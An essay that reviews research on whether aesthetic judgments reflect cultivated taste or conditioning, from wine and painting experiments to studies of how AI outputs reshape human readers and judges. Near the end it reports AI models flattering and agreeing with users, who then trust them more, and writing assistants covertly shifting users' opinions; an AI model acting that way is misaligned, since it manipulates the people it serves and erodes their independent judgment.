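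Wilbiks and Yi showed the same silent clips to 96 other novices, who were right 35.0 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Mehr, Scannell and Winner had already found that small changes to Tsay's method could remove or reverse her results. For example, people who could pick a winner from three performers could not do so from two. Wilbiks and Yi did not test musicians, so their experiment leaves open Tsay's separate claim that experts also judge better by sight than by sound.

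Even a successful replication would not show that the competition juries were prejudiced. The players' appearance may have swayed the juries, but a good performance may also look different from a bad one. Wilbiks and Yi give the example of a long, smooth stroke of a violin bow, which goes with a fluid sound. An observer could learn something real about the playing from seeing it.

A player's sex is much easier to classify as irrelevant. Many orchestras now hold auditions behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse, cited by Wilbiks and Yi, analysed audition records from the late 1950s to 1995. They estimated that the screen made women more likely to advance and to be hired, and that blind auditions increased the proportion of women among new players by 30 per cent. The screen also hides the bowing, but the jury can still hear its effects.

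### When the context belongs to the work

People can disagree about whether a cue is relevant to judging art even when they know exactly what it predicts. In *Categories of Art* (1970), the American philosopher Kendall Walton argued that a work's aesthetic qualities depend on the kind of work it is. He imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stand out from the wall in different degrees of relief. Picasso's flat picture seems violent and full of movement to us, but it might seem cold and lifeless to people used to guernicas. Walton thought that their response would be mistaken, because Picasso made a painting and his society recognised paintings as a kind of art.

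If Walton is right, someone who knows nothing about a work's origins may misjudge it however closely they look. The same problem occurs in a milder form with wine. A pale, light red can seem thin to a drinker who takes it for a Syrah and delicate to one who knows it is a Pinot Noir. In Wang and Spence's experiment, tasters may have disliked the fake rosé partly because they were judging a decent white wine as a rosé. Hiding the grape variety from a judge can therefore make the judgment worse, though hiding the price is usually harmless.

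Some philosophers go further and hold that context is what makes something art. Kirk and Freedberg attribute this view to Arthur Danto and apply it to another of Kirk's experiments, in which fourteen people without art training rated unfamiliar pictures higher when the label said they came from a gallery than when it said a computer had generated them. If an image's origin is part of what it is, the viewers had been told about two different kinds of object and could reasonably value them differently. But they may simply have been impressed by the word "gallery", and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone. The same dispute has returned with "made by AI" labels.

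In *Unbiased Awarding of Art Prizes?*, Sullivan-Bissett and Rush (2023) argue that there is reason to think implicit bias affects art prize juries' judgments, to the disadvantage of artists from marginalised groups. A jury could hide the artists' names, as orchestras hide auditioning musicians behind a screen, but this might remove information the jury needs to understand a work about the artist's own life.

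An experimenter can avoid much of this dispute by making a cue uninformative and telling the judges so. Suppose the experimenter sets the bottle prices by lottery and tells the judges. The prices then carry no information about the wine, even if prices usually do, so a judge whose scores still follow them is not using real knowledge. The same approach would work with dye. If judges know that half the red-looking glasses contain white wine, colour is no longer evidence that a wine is red, and a judge who can identify the wine by smell even 70 per cent of the time should rely on smell.

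The warning makes the test fairer, but also easier to pass without a cultivated taste. Paul could ignore a lottery price through self-control, or because he has been conditioned to like a flavour rather than a price. If 90 in 100 drinkers like Marta passed, and 80 in 100 like Paul, a pass would raise the probability that a stranger's taste is cultivated from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent, while a failure would lower it to 33 per cent.

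## Experiments that separate training from conditioning

An experimenter can't erase Marta's knowledge of Burgundy or Paul's fond memories of drinking it, but can approximate this by changing the wine in the way that should matter to Marta, or by changing Paul's opinion of the people he drank it with. Researchers have seldom run such experiments on taste. They have more often studied repetition, by showing people the same paintings repeatedly.

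### The Impressionists in the library

People may prefer famous paintings because the paintings are better, or because they have seen them so often. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, Cutting (2003) took 66 pictures that Caillebotte had collected or painted and matched each to another by the same artist, of a similar date, style and subject. To estimate how often people had come across each picture, he and an assistant counted its reproductions in Cornell University's library books. They found 4,232 reproductions in total. Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times, and a few pictures appeared only twice.

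When shown the pairs, 166 undergraduates preferred the more frequently reproduced picture 59 per cent of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. The preference rate was the same whether or not students had taken an art history course. Groups of older viewers and later students chose the more frequent picture 57 and 58 per cent of the time, but 63 children aged six to nine chose it only 51 per cent of the time.

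These results could mean that publishers reproduce the better pictures more often and adults can tell which those are. Several colleagues suggested this to Cutting, who replied in print, "I don't believe this for a moment." The children agreed fairly well with one another but seemed to be choosing the brighter colours. This suggests that any such quality isn't obvious to everyone, though people could still learn to see it as they grow up.

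The evidence from Caillebotte's collection is ambiguous in the same way. After his death the French state accepted part of it and rejected the rest. The accepted pictures now appear in books about five times as often as the rejected ones, and Cutting's students liked them better relative to their matched pairs. The difference in liking went away once he controlled for how often each picture appeared in books. But the state's officials may have picked the better pictures, and publishers then had good reason to reproduce them.

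Cutting therefore changed the exposure himself. Over 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds each and without comment. At a later lecture, 116 students chose the picture they preferred from each pair. They chose the more reproduced one 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the same pairs in the first study.

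The study was not randomised, because the comparison group had taken the course two years earlier, but it is good evidence that a few seconds of exposure can shift a preference. It does not show that quality has no influence. A student who sees a Pissarro four times may also notice more in it, and since every picture was by an accomplished painter, either noticing more or repetition alone could make it more attractive. An experiment would have to include bad paintings to separate the two effects.

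### Kinkade and Millais

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) compared paintings by the American Thomas Kinkade, whom many people love and many critics despise, with little-known works by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais that had roughly similar subjects and colours. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings at different frequencies during seven weeks of classes. A control group saw none of them until the end, when everyone rated all 60 paintings, 48 by Kinkade and 12 by Millais, on a ten-point scale of liking.

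The more often students had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it. Their ratings of Millais did not change significantly. A University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, reports that liking for Millais rose. But in their own summary of the research, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) claim only that it did not fall as it did for Kinkade.

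Repetition alone cannot explain why liking fell for one painter and not the other, so the students must have been responding to some difference between the paintings. Meskin and colleagues suggest that further viewings let the students see how garish Kinkade's colours were and how hackneyed his imagery was. They compare the paintings to a badly made ale, whose faults a drinker may miss in the first sip. Hume made much the same point about showy beauties.

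Boredom is another possible explanation, because repeated exposure can eventually reduce liking. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* notes that people may get bored sooner with simple images. If Kinkade's paintings are simpler than Millais's, students could have tired of them without noticing any faults. But they saw no painting more than about five times, and Cutting's students came to like pictures more after four viewings. Students may also have tired of Kinkade's style because the set had four times as many Kinkades as Millais paintings. That should have lowered the ratings of all the Kinkades, however, including those the students had seen least.

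Exposure may also have amplified a dislike that was already there. Mrkva and Van Boven found that exposure makes evaluations more extreme, and a conference poster by Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019) reports the effect named in its title, *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*. But according to Big Think, the students liked the Kinkades slightly more than the Millais paintings at first. Amplification could still explain the fall in liking if the students who disliked Kinkade from the start came to dislike him much more.

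The hardest objection to answer is that the experiment used only one bad painter. Kinkade differs from Millais in many ways besides merit, and any of them could have caused the fall in liking. The researchers chose Kinkade partly on their own judgment and partly on that of critics, so someone who thinks critics have merely been conditioned to despise him can say that British students share some of that conditioning. Meskin and colleagues themselves allowed that the cause might be "something else" besides an assessment of quality.

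The flat ratings for Millais add little evidence. The set included only 12 of his paintings, so a small rise would have been easy to miss. Repetition also often has no effect, as Chow (2022) found in four experiments with faces.

A replication would need several good and several bad painters, chosen before anyone knew how exposure affected liking for their work. When Meskin and colleagues began some online follow-ups, they considered using Armen Eloyan, whose paintings a critic had accused of "flagrancy of taste". They left him out because they started to like the paintings after looking at them for a while, and reasoned that they should have liked them less if the paintings were bad. But an experiment that excludes any bad painter whose work people come to like with exposure is almost certain to find that exposure lowers liking for bad art.

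Experiments can also separate learning from repetition by keeping the repetition and changing what people do while they look. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like difficult portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after only becoming familiar with them. Viewers who knew more about art came to like the portraits more even in the familiarity condition, possibly because they evaluated them unprompted. The beginners who evaluated the portraits may have discovered something in them, or may have persuaded themselves while trying to find something to say. Carbon and Hesslinger (2014), in *Stable aesthetic standards delusion*, used similar tasks and concluded that judgments of artistic quality come from exposure, elaboration and discourse together, not from any fixed standard.

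### Transfer to unfamiliar items

A transfer test uses items the judge has never encountered. If Marta has learned to perceive something in Burgundy, she should be able to find it in a similar wine that is new to her and judge the wine accordingly. Paul should like new wines that resemble his favourite, whether or not they share what he says he values in it.

Liking can spread to a very different subject without any training in it. In *Taste in Art*, Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017) had people rate art before and after a lecture. After a lecture that included pictures of histological stains (slices of body tissue dyed for the microscope), ratings rose for some kinds of abstract painting, although the lecture had nothing to do with art. A lecture on the history of a town, with no pictures, had no such effect. A lecture on art history raised the ratings of all the art, so people seem to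 have become more generous in general rather than better at telling paintings apart.

The transfer test therefore needs new items that resemble the familiar one but lack the quality the judge claims to like it for, or that have this quality without the resemblance. Suppose Marta and Paul both say they love their Burgundy for its fresh acidity, and suppose the wine also tastes slightly smoky. The experimenter serves them four unfamiliar wines blind.

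| New wine | Marta's score | Paul's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh and smoky | 93 | 92 |
| Fresh, not smoky | 91 | 84 |
| Smoky, not fresh | 84 | 90 |
| Neither | 82 | 82 |

Marta rates the fresh wines an average of 9 points higher than the others, and the smoky wines only 2 points higher. For Paul, the differences are 2 and 8 points. They give the same reason for loving the Burgundy, but only Marta's reason predicts what she will like next.

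A failure is harder to interpret, because even real training with beer and odours often does not carry over to new beers and odours. The new wines should therefore be similar to the old ones. A pass isn't conclusive either, because Paul might have drunk fresh, acidic wines at all those dinners and been conditioned to like acidity itself, in which case he would score the wines exactly as Marta does.

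### Undoing a conditioned liking

If Paul likes the Burgundy because of the company, we might expect his liking to fade once the dinners stop. Psychologists call it extinction when they present an item without the pleasant thing that used to accompany it, and counterconditioning when they pair the item with something unpleasant instead.

Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, tested both procedures in seven preregistered studies. They recruited 1,071 people online and analysed data from 882. Participants learned which key to press for each picture. The right key for an appetising food made one invented brand name appear, and the right key for a disgusting food made another appear. Two Chinese characters, each with its own key, led to the same two brand names but never appeared with a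 food.

After about 80 trials, people preferred the brand that followed the appetising food, with a large standardised effect of 1.25. They also preferred the character that shared its brand (0.93). The liking had spread through two links. Similarly, a person's affection for a friend might spread to the friend's favourite restaurant and then to a wine served there.

The researchers then tried to extinguish these preferences. In different studies, they removed the brand from the sequence with the food, from the sequence with the character, or from both, or they showed the characters and brands alone. Across the studies, extinction changed liking for the brands by 0.02 and for the characters by 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. One study found a modest fall in liking for the brands, but a larger study with nearly the same procedure did not. Hughes and colleagues also cite an earlier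 meta-analysis in which ordinary conditioned likings shrank after extinction but remained substantial.

Counterconditioning worked better when the researchers swapped the foods, so that the brand that had followed appetising pictures now followed disgusting ones. Brand ratings moved by 1.07 and character ratings by 0.68. Rearranging which character led to which brand had a weaker and less consistent effect. A timed sorting task, meant to measure more automatic preferences, showed no clear change in any of the studies.

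These were half-hour experiments with meaningless symbols, and the researchers tried to undo each preference minutes after creating it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated the second phase as a special case. Still, the results make it unsafe to conclude that a liking is cultivated just because it has outlasted the advertising. If Paul moved abroad and drank alone for a year, he might well go on giving the Burgundy 95 points.

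Counterconditioning isn't a good test of where a taste came from either, because it can also change a cultivated taste. If Marta got food poisoning on a night when she drank the Burgundy, she might be unable to drink it again for months, however well she understood it.

### Discrediting the source

Revaluation avoids this problem because the experimenter lowers Paul's opinion of the people at the dinners without involving the wine, and only then measures how much he likes it. If he likes the wine because he thinks those people are good company, his liking should fall. Marta's should fall by a point or two at most if she learns something equally unpleasant about her tasting group.

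The discovery that discredits the teacher must have nothing to do with wine. If Marta learns that her teacher took money from the estate to praise its bottles, she has good reason to doubt some of what he taught her, and might sensibly lower her score. Learning that he cheated at cards would give her no such reason. The experimenter should also measure how much Paul's score drifts when nobody is discredited, and should test him with the labels both hidden and visible. A fall only when he can see the label would mean that his liking was attached to the name, while a fall in both conditions would mean that his liking extended to the flavour as well.

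For ethical reasons, most of these experiments would have to stay in the laboratory. The experimenter could invent a likeable wine merchant, pair him with one of several similar wines, and later reveal that he was a swindler. Brands are easier to discredit, and sometimes their own conduct discredits them. If a researcher had collected blind scores for a fashionable estate's wine before a scandal over its treatment of workers, they could collect them again afterwards.

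A score that does not fall is weaker evidence than one that does. A conditioned liking that began with the friends may persist without them, as the brand preferences persisted without the food. Hughes and colleagues mention revaluation only as a procedure to compare with theirs in future, so their results do not show how often this happens. Suppose 50 in 100 drinkers like Paul and 10 in 100 like Marta would mark the wine down after the discovery. If the probability that a stranger's taste is cultivated starts at 50 per cent, a fall in the score would lower it to about 17 per cent, while no fall would raise it to only about 64 per cent.

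### Altering the reason

The alteration test changes the feature that a judge gives as the reason for a preference. If Marta says the Burgundy is good because of its acidity, the experimenter can reduce the acidity slightly and serve both versions blind. She should score the altered version lower, and her score should fall much less after an equally noticeable change to something she has not mentioned. If Paul has only picked up the word "acidity" at dinner, his score may not change, or it may fall after any change that makes the wine less like the one he knows.

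Researchers have often altered paintings in experiments, but they have seldom based the changes on the viewer's own reasons for a preference. Francuz, Zaniewski and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement Correlates of Expertise in Visual Arts*, chose 25 paintings with carefully balanced compositions. Iwo Zaniewski, a painter and photographer, made three altered versions of each, with slight, moderate or severe damage to the balance. Viewers saw the versions in pairs and chose the one that was more pleasant to look at. The task separated people who preferred the balanced compositions from people who did not, but these groups only partly matched the split between the 23 art students and the 19 students of other subjects.

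Familiarity also affected the choices, as the mere exposure effect would predict. Someone who has often seen a Matisse may prefer the original to any altered version, even if the alteration is an improvement. This was less of a problem for nine of the paintings, which were by Zaniewski, who is not well known. But Zaniewski also made all the alterations, so a viewer with a different and equally good sense of composition might have scored badly.

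Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, intensified the colours in reproductions of 16 paintings and showed both versions to 75 art students and 72 psychology students. The change had little effect on how much people liked the pictures, but the psychology students' other reactions became more positive and the art students became more confused. The art students had apparently responded to the change without altering their verdict. The experimenter should therefore alter the feature a judge has named, because a verdict that stays the same when some other feature changes may only mean that the judge does not care about that feature.

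The experimenter could deal with familiarity by correcting what the judge criticises instead of spoiling what she admires. Suppose Marta thinks her favourite Burgundy has slightly too much oak. If she can taste the difference and means what she says, she should prefer a version with less oak, even though she has never drunk it. If her preference comes from mere exposure, she should prefer the original.

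The method also suits writing, where no physical evidence can confirm a reader's judgment. Suppose a group of readers praise short stories that leave their endings unexplained. An editor could take a story they haven't read, add a paragraph explaining the ending, and give the original to half the group and the longer version to the other half. If the readers meant what they said, they should like the longer version less. Testing another version with a paragraph of the same length added elsewhere would show whether they simply preferred a shorter story.

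Alteration cannot identify every conditioned preference. If the dinners conditioned Paul to like smokiness, and he gives smokiness as his reason, his score will fall when the smokiness is removed. His reason is real, but it came from conditioning. Revaluation might detect this, since his liking for smokiness may fall with his opinion of his friends. An experimenter would therefore do best to run both tests. A score that changes with the altered feature, but doesn't fall with the judge's opinion of the friends, is hard to explain by a label or by continuing affection for them. It could still come from a conditioned flavour preference that has outlasted its origin, so the experimenter would also want to test whether the judge can discriminate anything that an untrained drinker cannot.

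The table compares the predictions for all the markers and tests. The last column assumes that the test is long enough and that nobody has prepared for it.

| Marker or test | If the taste is cultivated | If the preference is conditioned | How far the result separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The judge can tell apart the kinds of item they trained on | The judge may fail if the liking depends on a label, but may pass through familiarity or reward | A pass separates them weakly. A clear failure rules out flavour as the reason for preferring one item to the other |
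| Stability | Blind scores repeat within a day and may change over years of learning | Blind scores scatter if the liking depends on a label, but repeat if it depends on a flavour | Well for likings based on labels, hardly at all for those based on flavours |
| Agreement within one school or circle | Judges agree | Judges agree | Hardly at all |
| Agreement between judges with separate histories | Trained judges agree more than untrained people do | Agreement is no higher than among untrained people | Fairly well, if the histories really are separate |
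| Resistance to an irrelevant cue | Scores ignore a cue that the judge knows to be uninformative | Scores follow the cue if the liking depends on it | A failure is more informative than a pass, because self-control can also produce a pass |
| Repeated exposure to poor work | Liking falls as the faults become noticeable | Liking rises, though boredom or an existing dislike can make it fall | Moderately, if the experiment includes many artists and rules out boredom |
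| Transfer to unfamiliar items | Scores follow the feature the judge values | Scores follow resemblance to the familiar item | Fairly well, unless the judge has a conditioned liking for that feature. A failure may only mean that the training was narrow |
| Extinction | Liking persists | Liking usually persists | Hardly at all |
| Counterconditioning | Liking may fall, while discrimination remains | Liking may fall | Poorly |
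| Revaluation of the source | Liking barely changes | Liking falls if it still depends on the source | A fall separates them well, and no fall only weakly |
| Alteration of the stated reason | The verdict moves with the named feature, even toward a less familiar version | The verdict stays put, or falls after any change to the familiar version | Well, unless the judge names a feature they were conditioned to like |

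## What exposure to AI does to human judges

An AI-shaped judge is a person whose standards have changed through exposure to an AI system's outputs or advice. The change could be cultivation or conditioning. Researchers have found signs of both, though mostly in tasks with correct answers, such as spotting machine-written articles.

### Trained and untrained readers

The best data on taste itself come from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The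 28 trained readers had also written passages for the experiment, but none judged their own work. The other 516 were college-educated people recruited online.

At first the models worked only from instructions and sample passages. The trained readers preferred the human passages on both style (odds ratio 0.16) and quality (0.13), where 1 means no preference and a ratio above 1 means a preference for the AI passages. The general readers had no clear preference on style (1.06) but preferred the AI passages on quality (1.82).

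These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each is the odds that an AI passage wins divided by the odds that a human passage wins. Since one passage wins whenever the other loses, each ratio is the square of the odds that the AI passage wins. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers picked the AI passage about 27 per cent of the time, and 1.82 means that general readers picked it about 57 per cent of the time.

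Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality among the trained readers, but only 0.10 and 0.08 among the general readers. As a group, the general readers leaned toward the AI on quality, but they hardly agreed about particular passages. The experiment didn't test stability, so it can't show whether each of them had steady tastes or would have chosen differently the next day. The trained readers' agreement is also hard to interpret, because shared schooling could account for much of it. They all lived in the United States, none was older than 35, and nearly all had come through the same kind of writing programme.

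Their reasons are more informative. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the explanations of the 28 trained readers with those of 131 untrained ones. Untrained readers mostly praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more, quoted particular lines more often, and discussed the narrator's point of view and how the imagery worked. Sometimes trained readers independently picked out the same thing. Two objected to the same over-explained narration in an imitation of Annie Ernaux, and two singled out the image of an enamel-blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed.

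Two readers choosing from a whole passage would seldom pick the same image by luck, so they had probably noticed something that stood out. Their agreement doesn't show whether it made the writing better, since writing programmes teach students to dislike over-explanation. Background knowledge also helped readers judge the imitations. One untrained reader complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them.

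Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division in five existing collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They modelled each reader's choices statistically, using 17 measurable features of the text. The choices of one cluster, mostly untrained readers, depended more on readability and richness of vocabulary, while those of the other, mostly experts, depended more on the development of themes and the emotional course of the story. This is evidence about what a verdict depends on, which agreement alone cannot provide. But each collection used only one kind of reader, so the experts and the untrained readers judged different stories on different scales, and some of the division may come from the stories.

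### After the models had studied the books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The trained readers reversed their verdicts and now favoured the AI, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, or about 74 and 58 per cent of choices. The general readers favoured it by more, at about 80 and 70 per cent.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report the same reversal by majority vote. Panels of three trained readers preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7 per cent of pairs before the AI was fine-tuned, and the AI passage in 62 per cent afterwards. This is a second analysis of the same 28 people's judgments, so it does not independently confirm the first. The reversal also does not show that anyone's taste had changed, because the two comparisons used different passages.

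One explanation, favourable to the trained readers, is that they had been responding to the prose all along. Ordinary chatbot fiction is full of clichés, and a reader who dislikes clichés should think better of the AI's work once they are gone. An automatic detector flagged 97 per cent of the ordinary AI passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers tended to reject the passages that the detector scored as most machine-like, and this tendency largely disappeared afterwards. Their agreement about quality also rose from 0.41 to 0.67, though their agreement about style slipped from 0.58 to 0.54. On this account, the trained readers passed something like an alteration test, since their verdict changed when a fault they objected to was removed.

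The same figures would also fit if the trained readers had learned to recognise a chatbot's habits and to dislike passages that showed them, whatever their quality. Once those habits were gone, the readers would have had no other reason to prefer the human passages. Measured features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for only 16.4 per cent of the link between the detector's scores and the trained readers' choices. The rest could reflect faults that nobody measured or a distaste for machines.

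Fine-tuning also changed more than the clichés, and it brought the prose closer to authors these readers had probably learned to admire. A narrower change would separate the explanations better. An editor could add a harmless chatbot habit, such as a word chatbots favour, to some of the human passages. If trained readers marked those passages down as heavily as passages with a new cliché, they would be reacting to the sign of a machine rather than to a fault in the writing.

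Trained people sometimes mark work down because they think a machine made it. Gu and Li (2022), in *Who made the paintings*, showed 299 people paintings by human artists whose work they were unlikely to recognise. Some viewers read that an AI had generated the paintings, and others read that famous artists had painted them. Students and teachers from an art academy gave the paintings an average of 59.8 out of 100 under the AI label and 70.5 under the famous-artist label. Viewers without art training gave them 67.4 and 69.3.

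The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant, and some of it may come from the word "famous". Someone who agrees with Walton could also say that it is reasonable to value a machine's picture differently. But no machine had made these pictures, and the trained viewers evidently did not see enough in them to discount the label. Gu and Li tested resistance to a cue but not discrimination, because the set contained no AI paintings. The passages in the prose experiment were unlabelled, but a reader who recognised a chatbot's writing habits could have inferred the label.

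The writers later learned who had written each passage. A few weeks after the judging, 21 of them discussed AI-written passages they had unknowingly preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. One worried about having been "looking primarily for just readability". Some began to value writing for the writer's effort and intention instead of the words on the page.

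These interviews followed the same judges over time but recorded only what the writers said about their standards. The writer who noticed a weakness for easy prose may have learned something. But a writer who decides that effort matters most, just after finding out which passage took none, has changed her criterion and may not have seen anything new in either passage. New blind comparisons after the interviews would have shown whether any of this affected the writers' preferences.

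### Learning to notice

Exposure to AI can make people much better at recognising it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read non-fiction articles and say whether a human or an AI had written each one. In the first batch of 60, readers who seldom or never used AI for writing called 57 per cent of the AI articles AI-written, and about 52 per cent of the human ones. Frequent users called 93 per cent of the AI articles AI-written, and only 4 per cent of the human ones. If we treat each group's averages as one reader's scores, d′ is about 0.1 for the infrequent users and 3.2 for the frequent users. Yet the infrequent users were nearly as confident, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

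Over five batches, the majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong about only one article in 300. They knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the other readers suspected any fancy word. But some of this skill was narrow. One frequent user, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, mistook 30 per cent of the human articles for AI writing in the batch that included articles by Claude. Another caught only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers told it to write more like a human. The other three kept their high detection rates with both models.

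This is a comparison between groups, and people who edit for a living may have been closer readers to begin with. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, provide better evidence about the cause. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and told a randomly chosen group after each pair whether they had been right. The group given this feedback became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy. The group without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest.

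Both groups read the same amount of AI text, so the difference between them came from feedback rather than exposure alone. Russell's frequent users got no feedback during the experiment, but people who edit ChatGPT's drafts at work know that ChatGPT wrote them. The frequent users had presumably spent months practising on text whose source they knew.

Both experiments measured discrimination. Russell and colleagues did not ask which articles were better, and the closest Milička and colleagues came to measuring preference was asking which text was easier to read. A reader might recognize an AI-written article immediately and still prefer it.

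In one chess study, grandmasters seem to have learned what an AI values as well as how to recognise it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, plays better than any human. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted patterns from its internal workings and selected positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters each chose moves for 12 or 16 positions, studied AlphaZero's continuations, then chose moves for as many new positions. The paper's percentages imply that together they matched AlphaZero in 13 of 52 positions before studying and in 24 of 52 new ones afterwards.

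The gains ranged from one to five extra positions. The new positions may also have been easier, and no comparison group tried them without studying. But the players' comments suggest that they understood more. One grandmaster had moved a bishop straight to its natural square, but after seeing AlphaZero's line explained that a detour would have provoked Black into advancing a pawn, which White could attack later.

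The experiment followed the same judges and tested whether their improvement transferred to new items, which few studies of taste have done. It also measured agreement with the AI, because the correct answer was whichever move AlphaZero would have played. That standard is sensible in chess because AlphaZero's moves win games. If a model of literary quality replaced AlphaZero, the same improvement in four critics might only mean that they had learned which writing the model rates highly.

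### Absorbing a system's leanings

People can also learn an AI's mistakes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first had 50 people glance at sets of 12 faces and say whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65 per cent of the time.

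New participants first did the task alone and answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then did it with the network, giving their own answer on each trial before seeing the network's, so they could not copy it. Their "sad" answers still rose to 56.3 per cent on average and 61.4 per cent by the last block. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no significant drift, partly because those humans were less biased than the network.

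The drift looks like a change in response criterion, similar to Paul's growing readiness to suspect cork taint. The proportion of "sad" answers does not show whether the participants became better or worse at telling sad sets from happy ones.

The network exaggerated the human bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with the same slight bias toward "sad", it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, its output was "sad" every time, because the bias was the only pattern in the data. This may matter for taste, where people's judgments are often just as noisy. If general readers agree about prose with a kappa of only 0.08, a slight shared preference for easy sentences could be one of the few regular patterns in their ratings, and a model trained on those ratings could learn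 it and perhaps exaggerate it.

In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm made them overestimate by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 beforehand. The two algorithms had equal influence by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

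Glickman and Sharot could distinguish improvement from bias because they knew the correct percentage. With prose or paintings, either one would appear as the judge's ratings moving closer to the AI's. The participants' own reports would not distinguish the two either, since participants underestimated the harmful influence.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time. After looking at some of these pictures, people more often picked a white man when asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. People who had looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

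Writing assistants can shift opinions too. Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that kept suggesting sentences for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The standardised effects on opinion were small, at about 0.2 in each direction. Most participants did not notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

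The experiment compared randomly assigned groups and measured attitudes, not any of the four markers. A suggested argument also differs from a price or a logo because it may contain a good reason the writer had not considered. Some participants may have understood the issue better afterwards, but the experiment does not show how many, or whether the new opinions lasted.

Two later experiments with a total of 2,582 people found the same kind of shift, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Scientific American reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. This is discouraging for tests of resistance that warn judges about a cue and expect them to set it aside. Judges can ignore a price if they know a lottery set it, but they cannot easily go back to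 not having thought of an argument they have read.

Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, suggests why people fail to notice the effects of exposure to AI. Bhat interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. The writers spent much of the effort they would otherwise have put into forming ideas on reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. Because they could always reject or edit a sentence, they felt fully in control. In effect, they had become judges of the AI's prose who saw mainly the options it offered.

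AI systems can also reward their judges directly. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng's team, published in 2026, in which users trusted and preferred AI models more when the models flattered and agreed with them. The Transmitter adds that people often called such models "objective" or "fair" when the models had only repeated the users' own views. Paul's hosts rewarded him in a similar way when they complimented his choice of wine at dinners. The experiments measured how much people liked the models, and a user who sincerely calls a flattering model fair may be describing a conditioned preference in words that suggest cultivated taste.

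### Working without the tool

None of these studies tested the same readers' blind judgments of prose before and after months of using AI. The closest equivalents are studies from hospitals, where software now helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Spotting a polyp is a form of discrimination, and a laboratory can confirm the finding.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

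The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that a general trend, the season or other differences between the patients could still explain the fall. The doctors also kept using AI on other days and may have looked less carefully without it, which would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill.

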